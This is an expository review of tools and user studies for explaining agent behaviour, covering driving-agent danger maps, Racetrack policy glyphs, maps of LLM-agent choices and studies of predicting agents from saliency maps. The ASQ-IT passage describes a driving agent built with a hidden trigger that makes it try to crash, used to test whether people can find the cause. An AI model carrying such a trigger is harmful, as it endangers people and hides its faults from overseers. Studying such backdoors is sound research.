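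One researcher did find the map useful, pointing out "some real nice clusters" and one outlying patient, and took a cluster as a sign that the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. The colours support this to some extent, because the patients' readings determine where the dots go and the agent's choices determine their colours. If the agent had ignored the readings when choosing treatments, the colours would be mixed. It is less certain that the outlying patient was unusual, since a dot can look isolated on a flat map without being unusual in all six readings. The researcher could have checked this by comparing that patient's readings with the others in the panel of vertical scales.

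## A map of dangerous situations for a driving agent

The students who tested PolicyExplainer only had to interpret explanations they were given. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study in which people had the harder task of searching a driving agent's recorded runs for dangerous moments and explaining what had happened. The map in this study was designed for experts who inspect an agent before anyone uses it. It groups states by the car's position and by how close the car is to a crash, whatever action the agent takes.

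### Driving on a grid with traffic

The task extends Racetrack, a standard problem in which a car must cross a grid to a finish line without hitting a wall. At each step, the agent can raise or lower its speed along each axis by one cell per step, or leave it unchanged, which makes nine actions. If a car moving at three cells per step brakes, it moves two cells, then one, and then stops.

Gros and colleagues added other cars, which keep to the right-hand lane, move one cell per step and turn at random at junctions. They also added ice, which can make the car slide in a random direction, sand, which can stop it, and broken road, which can damage its tyres and limit it to one cell per step for the rest of the run. A route finder chooses the streets, so the agent only has to deal with nearby traffic and obstacles. By default, the environment, called PGTG, gives the agent 100 points in total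 for passing all the points along the route and takes away 100 for a crash. The agent learned by the same method as DQN, with a new random map for each run so that it could cope with maps it had not seen. (Meyer, Kuntz and colleagues (2026), in *PGTG*, present the environment as a benchmark for other researchers.)

Traffic makes the state space too large to map in full. One small Racetrack course has 233 free cells, so adding three other cars that could each be in any of those cells would multiply the number of states by more than 12 million. Gros and colleagues therefore recorded a set of runs and plotted only the dangerous states.

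### Counting the steps to a collision

D measures danger as the number of steps until the agent would hit another car if both kept their current speed and direction. Suppose the agent is four cells west of a crossing and moving east at two cells per step, while another car is two cells south of it and moving north at one cell per step. Both would reach the crossing in two steps, so D is 2. If their paths would not meet, the state is not critical. D is 0 in a crash, and the map shows states with a D from 0 to 3.

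Engineers call this measure time to collision. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), consider it useful when one car follows another, but much less valid at intersections for most methods of predicting motion. Here the other cars turn at random, so an oncoming car in the opposite lane may turn left across the agent's path even though no collision was predicted. The state counts as critical only after the turn, when there may be little time to react.

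The measure also treats walls differently from cars. Hitting a wall counts as a D of 0, but the steps leading up to it don't count as critical. An agent driving at three cells per step with four free cells before a wall has to brake immediately, because if it waits one step, it will cover three cells and then at least two more, and crash. The map would show the crash but not when the agent should have braked, and if the agent did brake in time, the map would show nothing.

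### Rings, filters and single runs

The map is a plan of the streets. A round symbol with four rings marks each place where the recording contains critical states. The innermost ring stands for crashes, and the other three stand for a D of 1, 2 and 3, moving outwards. The colour of each ring shows the number of states, and the inner rings are larger because they represent greater danger. Clicking on a symbol lists its states, and selecting one draws the predicted paths with a red cross where they meet.

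A second panel draws each critical state as a line across several vertical scales, much like PolicyExplainer's panel of patient readings. The scales include D, the agent's speed, the number of other cars in view, the distance to a wall and whether a crash followed. The user can filter the map by any of these. In one published example, the filter keeps only states with a D of 1, then separates those followed by a crash from those that weren't.

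The filters are important because the same D can mean very different things. For example, with one step left, a car moving at one cell per step can stop where it is, while a car moving at four cells per step will travel at least three more cells.

The colours also show counts rather than rates. If the agent passed one junction 1,000 times with 20 critical states, and another 10 times with five, the first would look more dangerous, even though only 2% of passes there produced a critical state, compared with 50% at the second (assuming at most one per pass).

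From the map, the user can open a single run, drawn as a chain of circles and arrows with a timeline underneath. Critical states are red and irregular ones are yellow, such as those in which the car slides or has damaged tyres. For the selected step, arrows show the agent's speed and acceleration, and the display compares its intended position with its actual one. The display also shows every cell the car crossed during the step and which of them made it slide. This helps the user tell the agent's mistakes from bad luck.

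A street without symbols may still be dangerous, because the map contains only what happened in the recorded runs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews methods that instead calculate unsafe regions from the neural network itself. One approach takes a box of states and calculates limits on the network's outputs for the whole box. The program marks the box safe if every output within those limits is safe, and unsafe if every one is unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the check. This covers states that no run has visited, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially. Most of these methods also check one decision at a time, so they can't show that a series of individually acceptable actions will end in a crash.

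### Danger compared with action

The map groups states by danger, not by what the agent does, so a single ring may include states in which the agent brakes, swerves or speeds up. A reader can therefore use the map to see where the agent is in danger, but not to predict which action it will take there.

*Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier tool from the same research groups, which instead maps the actions of an agent that drives without traffic. (Timo Gros and David Groß are different people, and both worked on both tools.) A state in this version consists only of the car's position and speed. The user picks a speed, and each cell then shows a coloured drop pointing in the direction the agent would accelerate, or a black circle if it would keep its speed. Cells with the same action have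 the same colour, so regions of similar behaviour stand out, as on the heater map.

These regions revealed faults that don't involve a collision, so a map of crashes would miss them. In one maze, the map for a stationary car showed several places where the fully trained agent would stay still, but a version from 70% of the way through training would have started towards the goal. On another course, an agent drove back to a goal in the upper left even when other goals were closer.

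The tool can also display the network's value estimates for all nine actions. Eight spikes around a ring represent the directions of acceleration, and the ring represents no change in speed. Each spike points outwards if its value is positive and inwards if it is negative. The display shows whether the chosen action was clearly the best or only slightly better than the others.

A simpler symbol shows the average of the nine directions, weighted by their values. Opposite directions can cancel out, as on the lander maps, so a tie between accelerating left and right can look the same as a tie among all nine actions.

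Twenty people who already knew about reinforcement learning tested the tool. They answered 84% of the multiple-choice questions about individual policies correctly, but the study had no comparison group. More than half preferred the simple coloured drops, and those who preferred the spikes were mostly the more experienced users.

The group's first tool, *TraceVis*, had already mapped danger, but as a probability. For each starting position and speed, it shows how often the agent crashes over many simulated runs. This avoids the problem with counts, but it relies on states consisting only of position and speed. With traffic, the probability would also depend on the positions of all the other cars.

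### Sixty-eight students and two tasks

Gros and colleagues tested the newer tool on 68 students, half of whom used the full version. The other half used a baseline that displayed the runs and marked where the car slid or another random effect occurred, but had no overview map, danger marks, speeds, actions or details within a step. All the students had unlimited time to practise and could ask questions. They could also consult a description of critical situations and two examples throughout.

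In part one, the students had 20 minutes to sort seven given situations into seven classes. The examples in this table are invented, and "noise" means the random effects of ice, sand and broken road.

| Critical? | Outcome | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Avoidable accident | The agent could brake for a crossing car but doesn't |
| Yes | Unavoidable accident | The agent is already too fast to miss the crossing car |
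| Yes | Accident caused by noise | The agent steers away but slides back on ice |
| Yes | No accident, thanks to the agent | The agent brakes in time |
| Yes | No accident, by luck | The other car turns off |
| No | Avoidable accident | The agent steers into a wall |
| No | Accident caused by noise | The car slides into a wall |

The tool group did better on every question except the first, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The published p-values range from 0.08 to 1.00 and cover only six of the seven situations. Gros and colleagues still conclude in their introduction that the tool improved people's ability to classify given situations, but part one doesn't establish this.

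The tool also marked critical states in red, which revealed part of the answer. Both groups could see whether a crash had happened. If each class came up once, someone who used only the crash information and guessed the rest would get two of the seven right on average. Someone who also knew whether the situation was critical would average three.

In part two, the students had 30 minutes to find one situation of each class themselves and explain why it belonged to that class. Two expert users marked the answers. The tool group gave about 15% more correct answers than the baseline group, and it correctly explained 90.14% of its own correct answers.

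Gros and colleagues describe the 90.14% as a 22% improvement. The baseline would be about 68% if they mean percentage points and about 74% if they mean a relative increase. Either way, if the tool group gave 15% more correct answers, it gave at least 40% more answers that were both correct and correctly explained.

The results of part two were significant at the 99% level. The effect, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread), was medium for correct answers and large for correctly explained ones. Gros and colleagues included all participants, even those who gave answers such as "the driver was asleep", and excluding some participants didn't change the results.

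### Why the two parts differ

Part of the difference is probably statistical. In part one, each test compared two groups of 34 people on a single question. If half of the baseline group got a question right, at least 26 people (76%) in the tool group had to get it right for the difference to be significant. In part two, the researchers seem to have combined the answers to all seven questions, giving up to 238 answers per group. A difference between 50% and 65% has a p-value of about 0.33 with 34 answers per group and about 0.001 with 238. Part one might also have been significant if they had combined its answers.

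However, because the answers are combined, the tests treat several answers from one person as independent, as in the study of policy updates. The results of part two are therefore probably less certain than the p-values suggest, though this alone is unlikely to explain a large effect.

The tasks in part two also suited the tool better. An overview helps little in classifying a situation that someone else has already found. But to find a crash caused by ice, the baseline group had to look through one run after another, while the tool group could filter the map for crashes and open the runs from there. The arrows and the details within each step probably helped with the explanations, since they show what the agent tried to do and what went wrong.

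Students could also choose clear examples in part two, whereas in part one they had to classify whatever they were given. The classes can be hard to tell apart. Gros and colleagues call one example an unavoidable accident in a caption, but in the text they call it an accident caused by noise. Both could be true if the car slid into a position from which it could no longer escape.

The study can't show how much the map itself helped, because the baseline group also lacked speeds, actions and danger marks. Adding a third group with all of these but no map would isolate the map's effect. *PGTG Trace Viewer for Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behaviour* (2025) makes the tool, its code and the study materials public, so anyone could run this test. It would also help if the graders didn't know which group an answer came from. The paper doesn't report whether they knew, and an explanation that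 mentioned the exact acceleration might have revealed the group.

### Finding events and predicting behaviour

The students could use their tool throughout, and every situation they classified or found had already happened. The study therefore measured how well people find and diagnose events with a tool. It didn't test whether they could predict the agent's behaviour in a new situation without the tool.

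Finding the cause of a fault comes closer to prediction, because someone who knows the cause can say when the fault will happen again. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) tested whether people could find a cause using a tool that lets them request video clips of a driving agent by describing how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. They built an agent that drove normally until it was in a certain lane and just above another car on the screen, at which point it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students looked for this trigger, eight with the tool and five with a fixed set of 40 clips that a program had selected as important.

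The final scores averaged 1.88 out of 3 for students who could request clips and 1.4 for students with fixed clips, but the groups were too small for a statistical test. Before using the tools to check their ideas, the groups had scored 1.0 and 2.0, respectively. The second group's score fell partly because listing the right trigger among several guesses earned two points at first, while the final answer had to be a single guess, which could not score two. Students with fixed clips complained that they couldn't find the cases they needed to rule out an idea. The filters on the driving map might help, since a user can look for situations in which a suspected cause was present but no crash followed.

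Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked people to judge situations in which they had not seen the agent act. The paper calls a state critical if the agent's best action has a much higher estimated value than the average action. PolicyExplainer ranks states by the same measure. Unlike D, this measure depends on the agent's own estimates, so a dangerous state is missing from the list if those estimates don't reflect the danger, and its absence can be a useful warning.

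Sixty people learned about two agents that drove on a simulated highway, one of which had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw ten critical states for each agent, another saw ten random states, and the third watched a minute of driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only the group that saw critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take over from the worse agent.

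People may take control out of caution, so doing so is not quite a prediction that the agent will fail. In a separate study with the game Pong, almost half of the people who had seen the agent act correctly in a similar state still chose to take over. Researchers could test prediction more directly with the grid-world agent, because it can drive on maps it has never seen. They could let people study its crashes on one map, take the tool away, and ask them to mark where it will crash on another.

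## Maps of the paths open to a language-model agent

Measurements such as speed and distance to a wall could describe the driving agent's situation, but an agent built on a language model has no such measurements. It receives a task in ordinary language, writes its next step as text (such as code or a web search), reads the result and writes another step. Its state is usually everything it has read and written so far.

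The earlier mapping methods are hard to apply when the state is a text. A decision tree needs variables to compare with thresholds, and a text doesn't come with any. The text also gets longer at every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and two runs of the same task soon differ at least in their wording. A map that counted every difference would put each state in its own region and be as long as the recording.

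Researchers therefore have to decide which differences to ignore. *Back to the Definition* (2026) treats two texts as the same state if they match exactly or if a program that converts text to numbers gives them similar enough numbers. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses numbers of this kind to map up to 50 runs of one task. It clusters the steps, each consisting of an action and the response to it, and puts steps that fit no cluster into one leftover group. The map colours each cluster from red to green by the success rate of the runs that passed through it.

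Using only the order of the clusters, a simple classifier could often predict whether a run would succeed. Given one successful and one failed run, it scored the successful one higher 69% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of task. But the clusters group single steps, not whole states, so two runs in the same cluster can have very different histories. Each map also covers only one task.

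Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, look for a state shorter than the agent's full history. A small program keeps a summary and updates it after each step from the old summary, the last action and the new observation. They consider the summary good enough if the agent succeeds about as often with it as with the full history. In text-based tasks, such programs cut the text the agent had to read by up to 71% for household tasks and 57% for science tasks, with no detectable loss of success. People can read the program to see which facts it keeps, and those facts could serve as variables for a map. However, the agent may succeed as often with the summary while taking different actions, so the map might not describe an agent that reads its full history.

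### Mapping the choices instead of the states

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) map the different ways an agent could have completed one task, without dividing up states.

In their example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes the children live in the state and reports the correct price for residents. The teacher checks the agent's steps, finds nothing wrong, and has to pay a surcharge at the door. The answer was "task-valid", meaning it satisfied the request as written, but not "user-valid", because it didn't fit the teacher's situation.

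A path is a set of choices that leads to one outcome. A path map would show the decision point (whether the children are residents), the alternatives (yes or no) and the outcomes (two prices). The agent finishes the task without asking questions, and the user studies the alternatives afterwards.

To find out how such maps could look, the researchers searched 2,402 papers and picked 56 with interactive displays of alternatives. From these they derived eight design choices:

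- the purpose of showing alternatives
- how the decisions depend on one another
- whether the user or the agent proposes and selects alternatives
- when they do so
- how many alternatives to show
- what explanations to add
- how to draw the map
- what the user can do with it

The second choice affects the drawing most directly. A tree can show that an early decision limits later ones, while independent decisions fit easily into a table. The design space doesn't specify how an agent should find good alternatives, and in the study people supplied them.

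### Nine answers to one question

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of data-analysis problems for testing agents. One problem is to determine whether having children makes people less likely to have extramarital affairs. Eleven trained analysts worked on the problems independently, then judged whether each other's choices, and others suggested by the language model GPT-4, were defensible.

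One analysis might compare parents with childless people. Parents have usually been married longer, so if affairs become more likely over time, an effect of time would look like an effect of having children. A second analysis might adjust for the length of the marriage and find a smaller effect or the opposite one. A third might use the same variables as the second but a different statistical model. The estimates from the nine real analyses on the map ranged from negative to positive.

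Each analysis is a column, and the columns are ordered from the lowest result to the highest. The rows are alternatives, grouped by decision point, so "gender" is one row in the group of variables that an analysis can adjust for. A box marks each alternative that an analysis used, so the boxes in a column show its path. Reading along a row shows whether analyses that share a choice tend to have similar results, though with only nine columns, the similarity may be due to another choice that often accompanies it. Clicking on the map opens explanations and code.

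An agent called DataVoyager wrote the code for all nine analyses, but it made none of the choices on the map. The map starts from a single state, the user's request, and shows some of the ways to continue, so it isn't a partition of the agent's states. A similar map for the heater would show one cold morning and nine ways to warm the room. The nine paths are distinct, but they don't cover every possible analysis, and the map doesn't show how likely the agent is to take each one. A reader can use it to see which results go with which choices, but not to predict which choices the agent will make.

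### One analysis, three or all nine

The study had 48 participants who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each worked on two questions, the one about affairs and another about whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys are more likely to win fights. For one question, they saw a single analysis, the one with either the lowest or the highest result. For the other, half of them saw three analyses (the lowest, the median and the highest) and half saw all nine. The researchers described all the results as AI-generated.

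Before and after seeing the results, participants marked the effect they thought most likely and a range of plausible alternatives. The researchers then calculated how much weight each person gave to an extreme result:

weight = (final belief − first belief) ÷ (displayed result − first belief).

Someone who moves from 0 to 6 after seeing a result of 10 gives it a weight of 0.6. When several results were shown, the formula used the one the person had moved towards. The weight becomes erratic if the first belief is close to the result. For example, moving from 9.9 to 9 after seeing a 10 gives a weight of −9. The researchers removed weights below −0.5 or above 1.5, which they had not planned to do.

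| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Plausible range of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance of final belief from the median result (standardised) | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Width of the range people thought plausible (share of the scale) | +0.02 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
| Time spent studying the results | +138 seconds | +103 to +173 seconds |
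| Difficulty of the material (1 to 9) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Difficulty caused by the presentation (1 to 9) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
| Effort put into learning (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

The drop in weight is good evidence that seeing alternatives stops people from relying too much on one extreme answer. The move towards the median is less impressive because the screen showed the median whenever people saw several analyses, but not when they saw one. Someone could get close to the median by copying it, without understanding why the results differed. Five participants described relying on it in this way.

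The third row is more worrying because the range people considered plausible hardly widened. The results pointed in both directions, so anyone who understood how much depended on the analyst's choices should have become less certain.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that showing more alternatives brings diminishing returns and that a sample of three is a promising compromise, but the data are too uncertain to settle this. People who saw nine gave extreme results 0.08 less weight than those who saw three, but the plausible range is from 0.25 less to 0.10 more. The ranges for the other six measures also include zero. Showing three may spare the reader some effort, but it doesn't save computing, because someone has to run all nine analyses to find the lowest, median and highest.

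Participants seldom thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or model. This supports showing people alternatives, and about two-thirds of participants preferred the map to the single analysis. But the study measured what people believed about marriages and monkeys, and it didn't ask them to predict what the agent would do.

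### Maps of choices that agents made

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) mapped analyses in which the agents did make the choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, they asked agents whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They told some agents to hold a view for or against immigration and others to start without one. Each agent tried about 100 analyses. The researchers kept the 4,392 that passed a check for major errors and drew them in the same format of columns and rows.

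This map shows that agents with a pro-immigration view more often measured immigration by the number of recent arrivals, which tended to produce positive results. Agents with the opposite view more often counted all immigrants living in a country, which tended to produce negative results. Someone who knew an agent's instructions could therefore better guess both its choices and its answer. Human experts checked individual analyses, but this didn't test whether people could read the map.

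Mapping thousands of analyses also requires working out which choices are alternatives to each other. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used language models to do this for 204 analyses by agents and 19 by human teams, all about whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Its program extracts decisions from the code and merges those that do the same thing. It then treats two decisions as alternatives at the same fork if a competent analyst could not make both in the same script. For example, dropping players with no skin-tone rating and filling in the missing ratings would be alternatives, while adjusting for a player's age and adjusting for his position would not. Extracting decisions from the code matters because the agents' written reports included only about 64% of them.

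The map had 777 options at 317 forks. When the researchers repeated the grouping on identical input, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. The common forks were much more stable. When they rebuilt the whole map twice, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one build also appeared in the other.

The program highlights 17 forks as "pivotal", meaning that at least a quarter of analyses reach them and the analyses are split between the options. It counts never reaching a fork as one of the options, so a fork that only half the analyses reach qualifies as evenly split even if they all make the same choice there. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested the map with users.

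### AgensFlow's record of a coordinator's choices

Koenigstein (2026), in *AgensFlow*, maps a program that coordinates several language-model agents. At each step, this coordinator decides which role to call (such as a planner, a solver or a verifier) and which model should fill it, or skips a role altogether. It doesn't look at the full text when it chooses. It uses a compressed description called a signature, which has three parts:

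- one of six labels for the type of task, such as "ambiguous" or "high risk"
- seven yes-or-no marks for which pieces of work exist, such as evidence or a draft answer
- rough levels for four estimates: correctness, uncertainty, risk of contradiction and sufficiency of evidence

Three levels for each estimate would give 6 × 2⁷ × 3⁴ = 62,208 possible signatures. The graph that the coordinator built from 60 tasks about failures in computer systems had 443 nodes.

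The signatures partition the situations the coordinator observes, since each situation has exactly one signature, but they don't partition the much richer states of the agents it directs. Compressing situations into signatures also hides important differences. Producing a draft raises the estimate of correctness whether or not the draft is right, so a good answer and a confident mistake can have the same signature. Koenigstein acknowledges that broader levels let the coordinator learn from more runs at once but may merge situations that call for different choices.

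For each choice at each signature, the graph stores the numbers of visits and failures, the average reward and its variance, and the amount of text used. The reward is a language model's rating of the run, minus penalties for cost and retries. Unlike the arrows in a policy graph for a reinforcement-learning agent, these figures don't show which node comes next.

The coordinator uses this record to make its decisions, so the graph isn't a surrogate that might imitate it badly. Even so, a reader can't predict the next choice from the average rewards alone. The coordinator tries every new option once, then picks the one with the highest score:

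average reward + c × √(log(N + 1) ÷ n) − 0.5 × failure rate,

where N is the number of visits to the signature, n is the number of times the coordinator has made that choice there, and c shrinks from 1.4 to 0.5 as visits accumulate. The middle term favours choices it has tried less often. Suppose that after 50 visits, when c is 0.7, a concise solver has 40 uses, an average reward of 0.70 and no failures. A solver that cites evidence has 10 uses, an average of 0.60 and a failure rate of 10%. Their scores are 0.92 and 0.99, so the coordinator picks the second, although the first has earned more.

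The stored rewards also depend on which judges rate the runs. Starting from a graph learned on other tasks raised the final quality score by 0.052 with one language model as judge, but by only 0.012 with three judges.

Koenigstein calls the graph "auditable" because an operator can open it and inspect the preferred choices, but reports no test of whether people understand it. The graph has about seven times as many nodes as the robot-team graph that Boggess and colleagues considered too complex to read.

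Two small studies have tested how well people can look up what an agent has already done, using tools that display individual runs. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) draws the runs of programming agents as graphs. Five people searched such runs for information, and with an ordinary text viewer they succeeded in only 2 of 25 attempts. They rated the graphs 8 to 9 out of 10, but the search tasks may have favoured a visual display. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people found information in recorded runs faster with a new interface than with a standard dashboard.

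## Whether visual explanations help people predict an agent

Researchers have seldom asked people to predict an agent's actions from a map of regions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that Topin and Veloso published their policy graphs without an experiment on people, as did the developers of an algorithm that builds decision-tree policies. Later studies of policy graphs partly filled this gap, but the students in the driving study explained past events rather than predicting new ones. Most controlled studies of prediction test other kinds of explanation, such as saliency maps, bar charts, video clips and written text.

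### Pictures compared with common sense

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested saliency maps of an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man. Their program hides one object at a time, such as a ghost or a cherry, and recalculates the value of the agent's action. If the value is 12 with the cherry and 9 without it, the cherry contributes 3. The map shades each object by its contribution, but viewers can't easily tell what the object is or where the walls of the maze are.

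Forty people watched ten video clips, each of which stopped just before Pac-Man had to choose a direction. Half of them then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw the saliency maps for the same three frames. The saliency group predicted the direction correctly 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. With only 20 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in favour of the screenshots to 9 points in favour of the maps. The study also had no group that saw the clips alone, so it can't show whether either the screenshots or the maps helped.

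The results varied widely between clips, which the averages don't show. The screenshot group did significantly better on one clip and the saliency group on two. In one of those two, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three-quarters of the screenshot group predicted that it would go left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the saliency group, 60% correctly predicted that it would go down. The screenshot group seems to have assumed that the agent had the same goals as a human player.

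Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, also found that the benefit of an explanation depended on the situation. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects at each step. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies. They split 124 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI, into four groups. After each of the agent's decisions, one group saw saliency maps, another saw "reward bars", a third saw both, and a control group saw only the attack and the score.

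Reward bars split the agent's value estimate for an action into parts. An attack with a value of 70 might have one bar of +100 for destroying an enemy fort and another of −30 for damage to a friendly one. The bars let people see why the agent prefers one attack to another, which the totals alone don't show.

Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before they saw its explanation, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. Someone who studied a map and then put it away would face a similar task. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ten of the decisions fell into three patterns:

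| Decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% in the control group |
| 6, 9 and 11 | Highest in the control group, lowest in the group with both explanations |
| 4, 10 and 12 | No more than 25% in any group |

Most people could predict decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13 without explanations, so the explanations had little room to help. At decision 6, people in the control group could succeed by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. One person who had both explanations tried to weigh the agent's health, then whether each object was a friend or an enemy, then the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target.

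Decisions 4, 10 and 12 went against people's intuitions. At decision 4, the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of the tank that was threatening one of its allies. Only 19 people predicted this. Of those, 13 had seen reward bars, but so had about half of all participants, so the split could easily be chance. At decision 10, nobody who saw only reward bars predicted correctly. Accuracy did not improve over the session in any group.

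Anderson and colleagues conclude that the group with both explanations sometimes had too much information. The timing data support this, because at every decision the two explanations together added more time, relative to the control group, than the sum of what each added alone. Members of this group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. If explanations made no difference, the control group would be the most accurate and the group with both explanations the least accurate at one decision in 12 on average, and at three or more of the 14 decisions about 10% of the time.

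At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher on these descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), although it had done worse at some of the predictions. One reason may be that a good description can include facts that don't affect the agent's next action. For example, eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent expected to lose points for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies. A developer would want to know about this fault, but knowing about it would rarely change a prediction, because the agent attacked its allies only when it had no other option.

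### Choosing which situations to show

An explanation's usefulness may depend more on which situations it includes than on how it marks them. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested both factors with 133 online workers and three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent learned from the game's usual score, another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

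Each participant saw short clips of the agents. For half of the participants, a program picked situations at random from a recording, so common situations were more likely to appear. For the other half, it picked the situations with the largest gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, and skipped any too similar to one it had already picked. For example, action values of 10, 9 and 2 give a gap of only 1, because the agent has a nearly equal alternative, while values of 10, 3 and 2 give a gap of 7. Half of each group also saw a saliency map, shown as green highlighting on the video.

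Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent and chose the better player from each pair of agents.

| Clips | Saliency map | Score for naming objects | Correct choice of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common situations | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Common situations | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important situations | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important situations | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people important situations significantly improved their scores for naming objects, both with and without saliency maps. It also helped them choose the better agent, but significantly so only without saliency maps. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either task. The result closest to significance was the rise from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). The tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only for improvements, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.12.

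Many participants seem to have ignored the highlighting. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for naming objects mentioned it, and even fewer of their reasons for choosing an agent did. Some found it hard to follow in a moving video.

This is relevant to region maps because a mapmaker also has to decide which states to show in the most detail. TripleTree gives the most detail to states the agent visits often, which resembles choosing clips of common situations. The study suggests that readers might learn more about an agent's aims if the map gave more detail to states where the choice of action matters. But participants judged the agents' aims and quality and never predicted a next action, so common states might still be the best ones to show for everyday predictions.

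### Confidence and accuracy

Someone who uses an explanation needs to know when to rely on their own prediction. Towers and colleagues measured this when they tested whether people could identify which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent had learned to pursue. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The table groups the two lowest ratings together and the two highest together, and gives the number of answers in brackets.

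| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video clip of a similar situation | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
| Forecast of future rewards | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
| Sentence naming the next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

People gave 859 confident answers, and only 38% of these were correct. Accuracy rose with confidence when people saw video clips. With the sentence about the next action, they were confident more than half of the time but did little better than chance (25%). Confidence therefore indicated accuracy only for the video clips, which worked best, and people had no way of knowing which explanation worked best.

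For each of the four goals, the most common answer among people shown the saliency maps was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, people most often thought it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the objects people thought mattered for a given goal differed from those the network relied on. A person who sees that the agent's choice depends on nearby dots may assume it is trying to eat them, but the map shows only that the dots affected the choice.

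High accuracy on a single goal can also be misleading. People who read the sentence about the next action identified the goal of surviving 46.5% of the time, far more often than the other goals. But they chose "survive" for 144 of all 400 questions, and guessing "survive" at that rate would have been right on about 36% of the survival questions. People who saw the reward forecast did best when the agent was trying to lose a life (50.5%), but this was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could identify it from the minus sign alone.

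### Putting a region into words

TripleTree can write the edges of a box as a list of conditions. A mapmaker could label the region with this list or try to describe in ordinary language what the agent is doing there. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares these two options without drawing a map.

They fitted a decision tree to an agent and took the path through the tree that led to its current action. This path is the list of conditions that defines a region. They then gave a language model the path and a description of the task, and asked it to explain the action.

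The experiment used a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The 29 participants watched part of a mission, predicted an agent's next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from a language model given the path, a language model given recorded examples of the agent's behaviour instead, a template that turned the path directly into sentences, or a human expert.

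Zhang and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3. The table shows how many times higher the odds were with the language model's explanation of the path than with each alternative. The plausible ranges are based on the published margins of error.

| Compared with | Odds ratio | Plausible range |
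|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 1.5 to 11 |
| Language model with recorded examples | 14.2 | 6 to 33 |
| Path turned directly into sentences | 18.1 | 5 to 61 |

If people were right 40% of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 4.0 would raise this to 73%. The other two ratios would then imply that people were right only 16% of the time with the explanation based on examples and 13% with the path in sentences. The real percentages may differ, but going by the ratios, both of these explanations seem to have been worse than none. This is tentative, because Zhang and colleagues don't report a test of it and the ranges are wide. If it holds, labelling a region with a list of its conditions might also make people's predictions worse.

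The mission shows why such a list might mislead. One type of engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds any, while another explores every room first. Both may now be heading east. The explorer's path checks only which rooms are unexplored, and a reader has to notice that it never checks for rubble. The language model can spare the reader this step by explaining that the engineer is still exploring. The reader can then predict that it will pass the next pile of rubble without clearing it.

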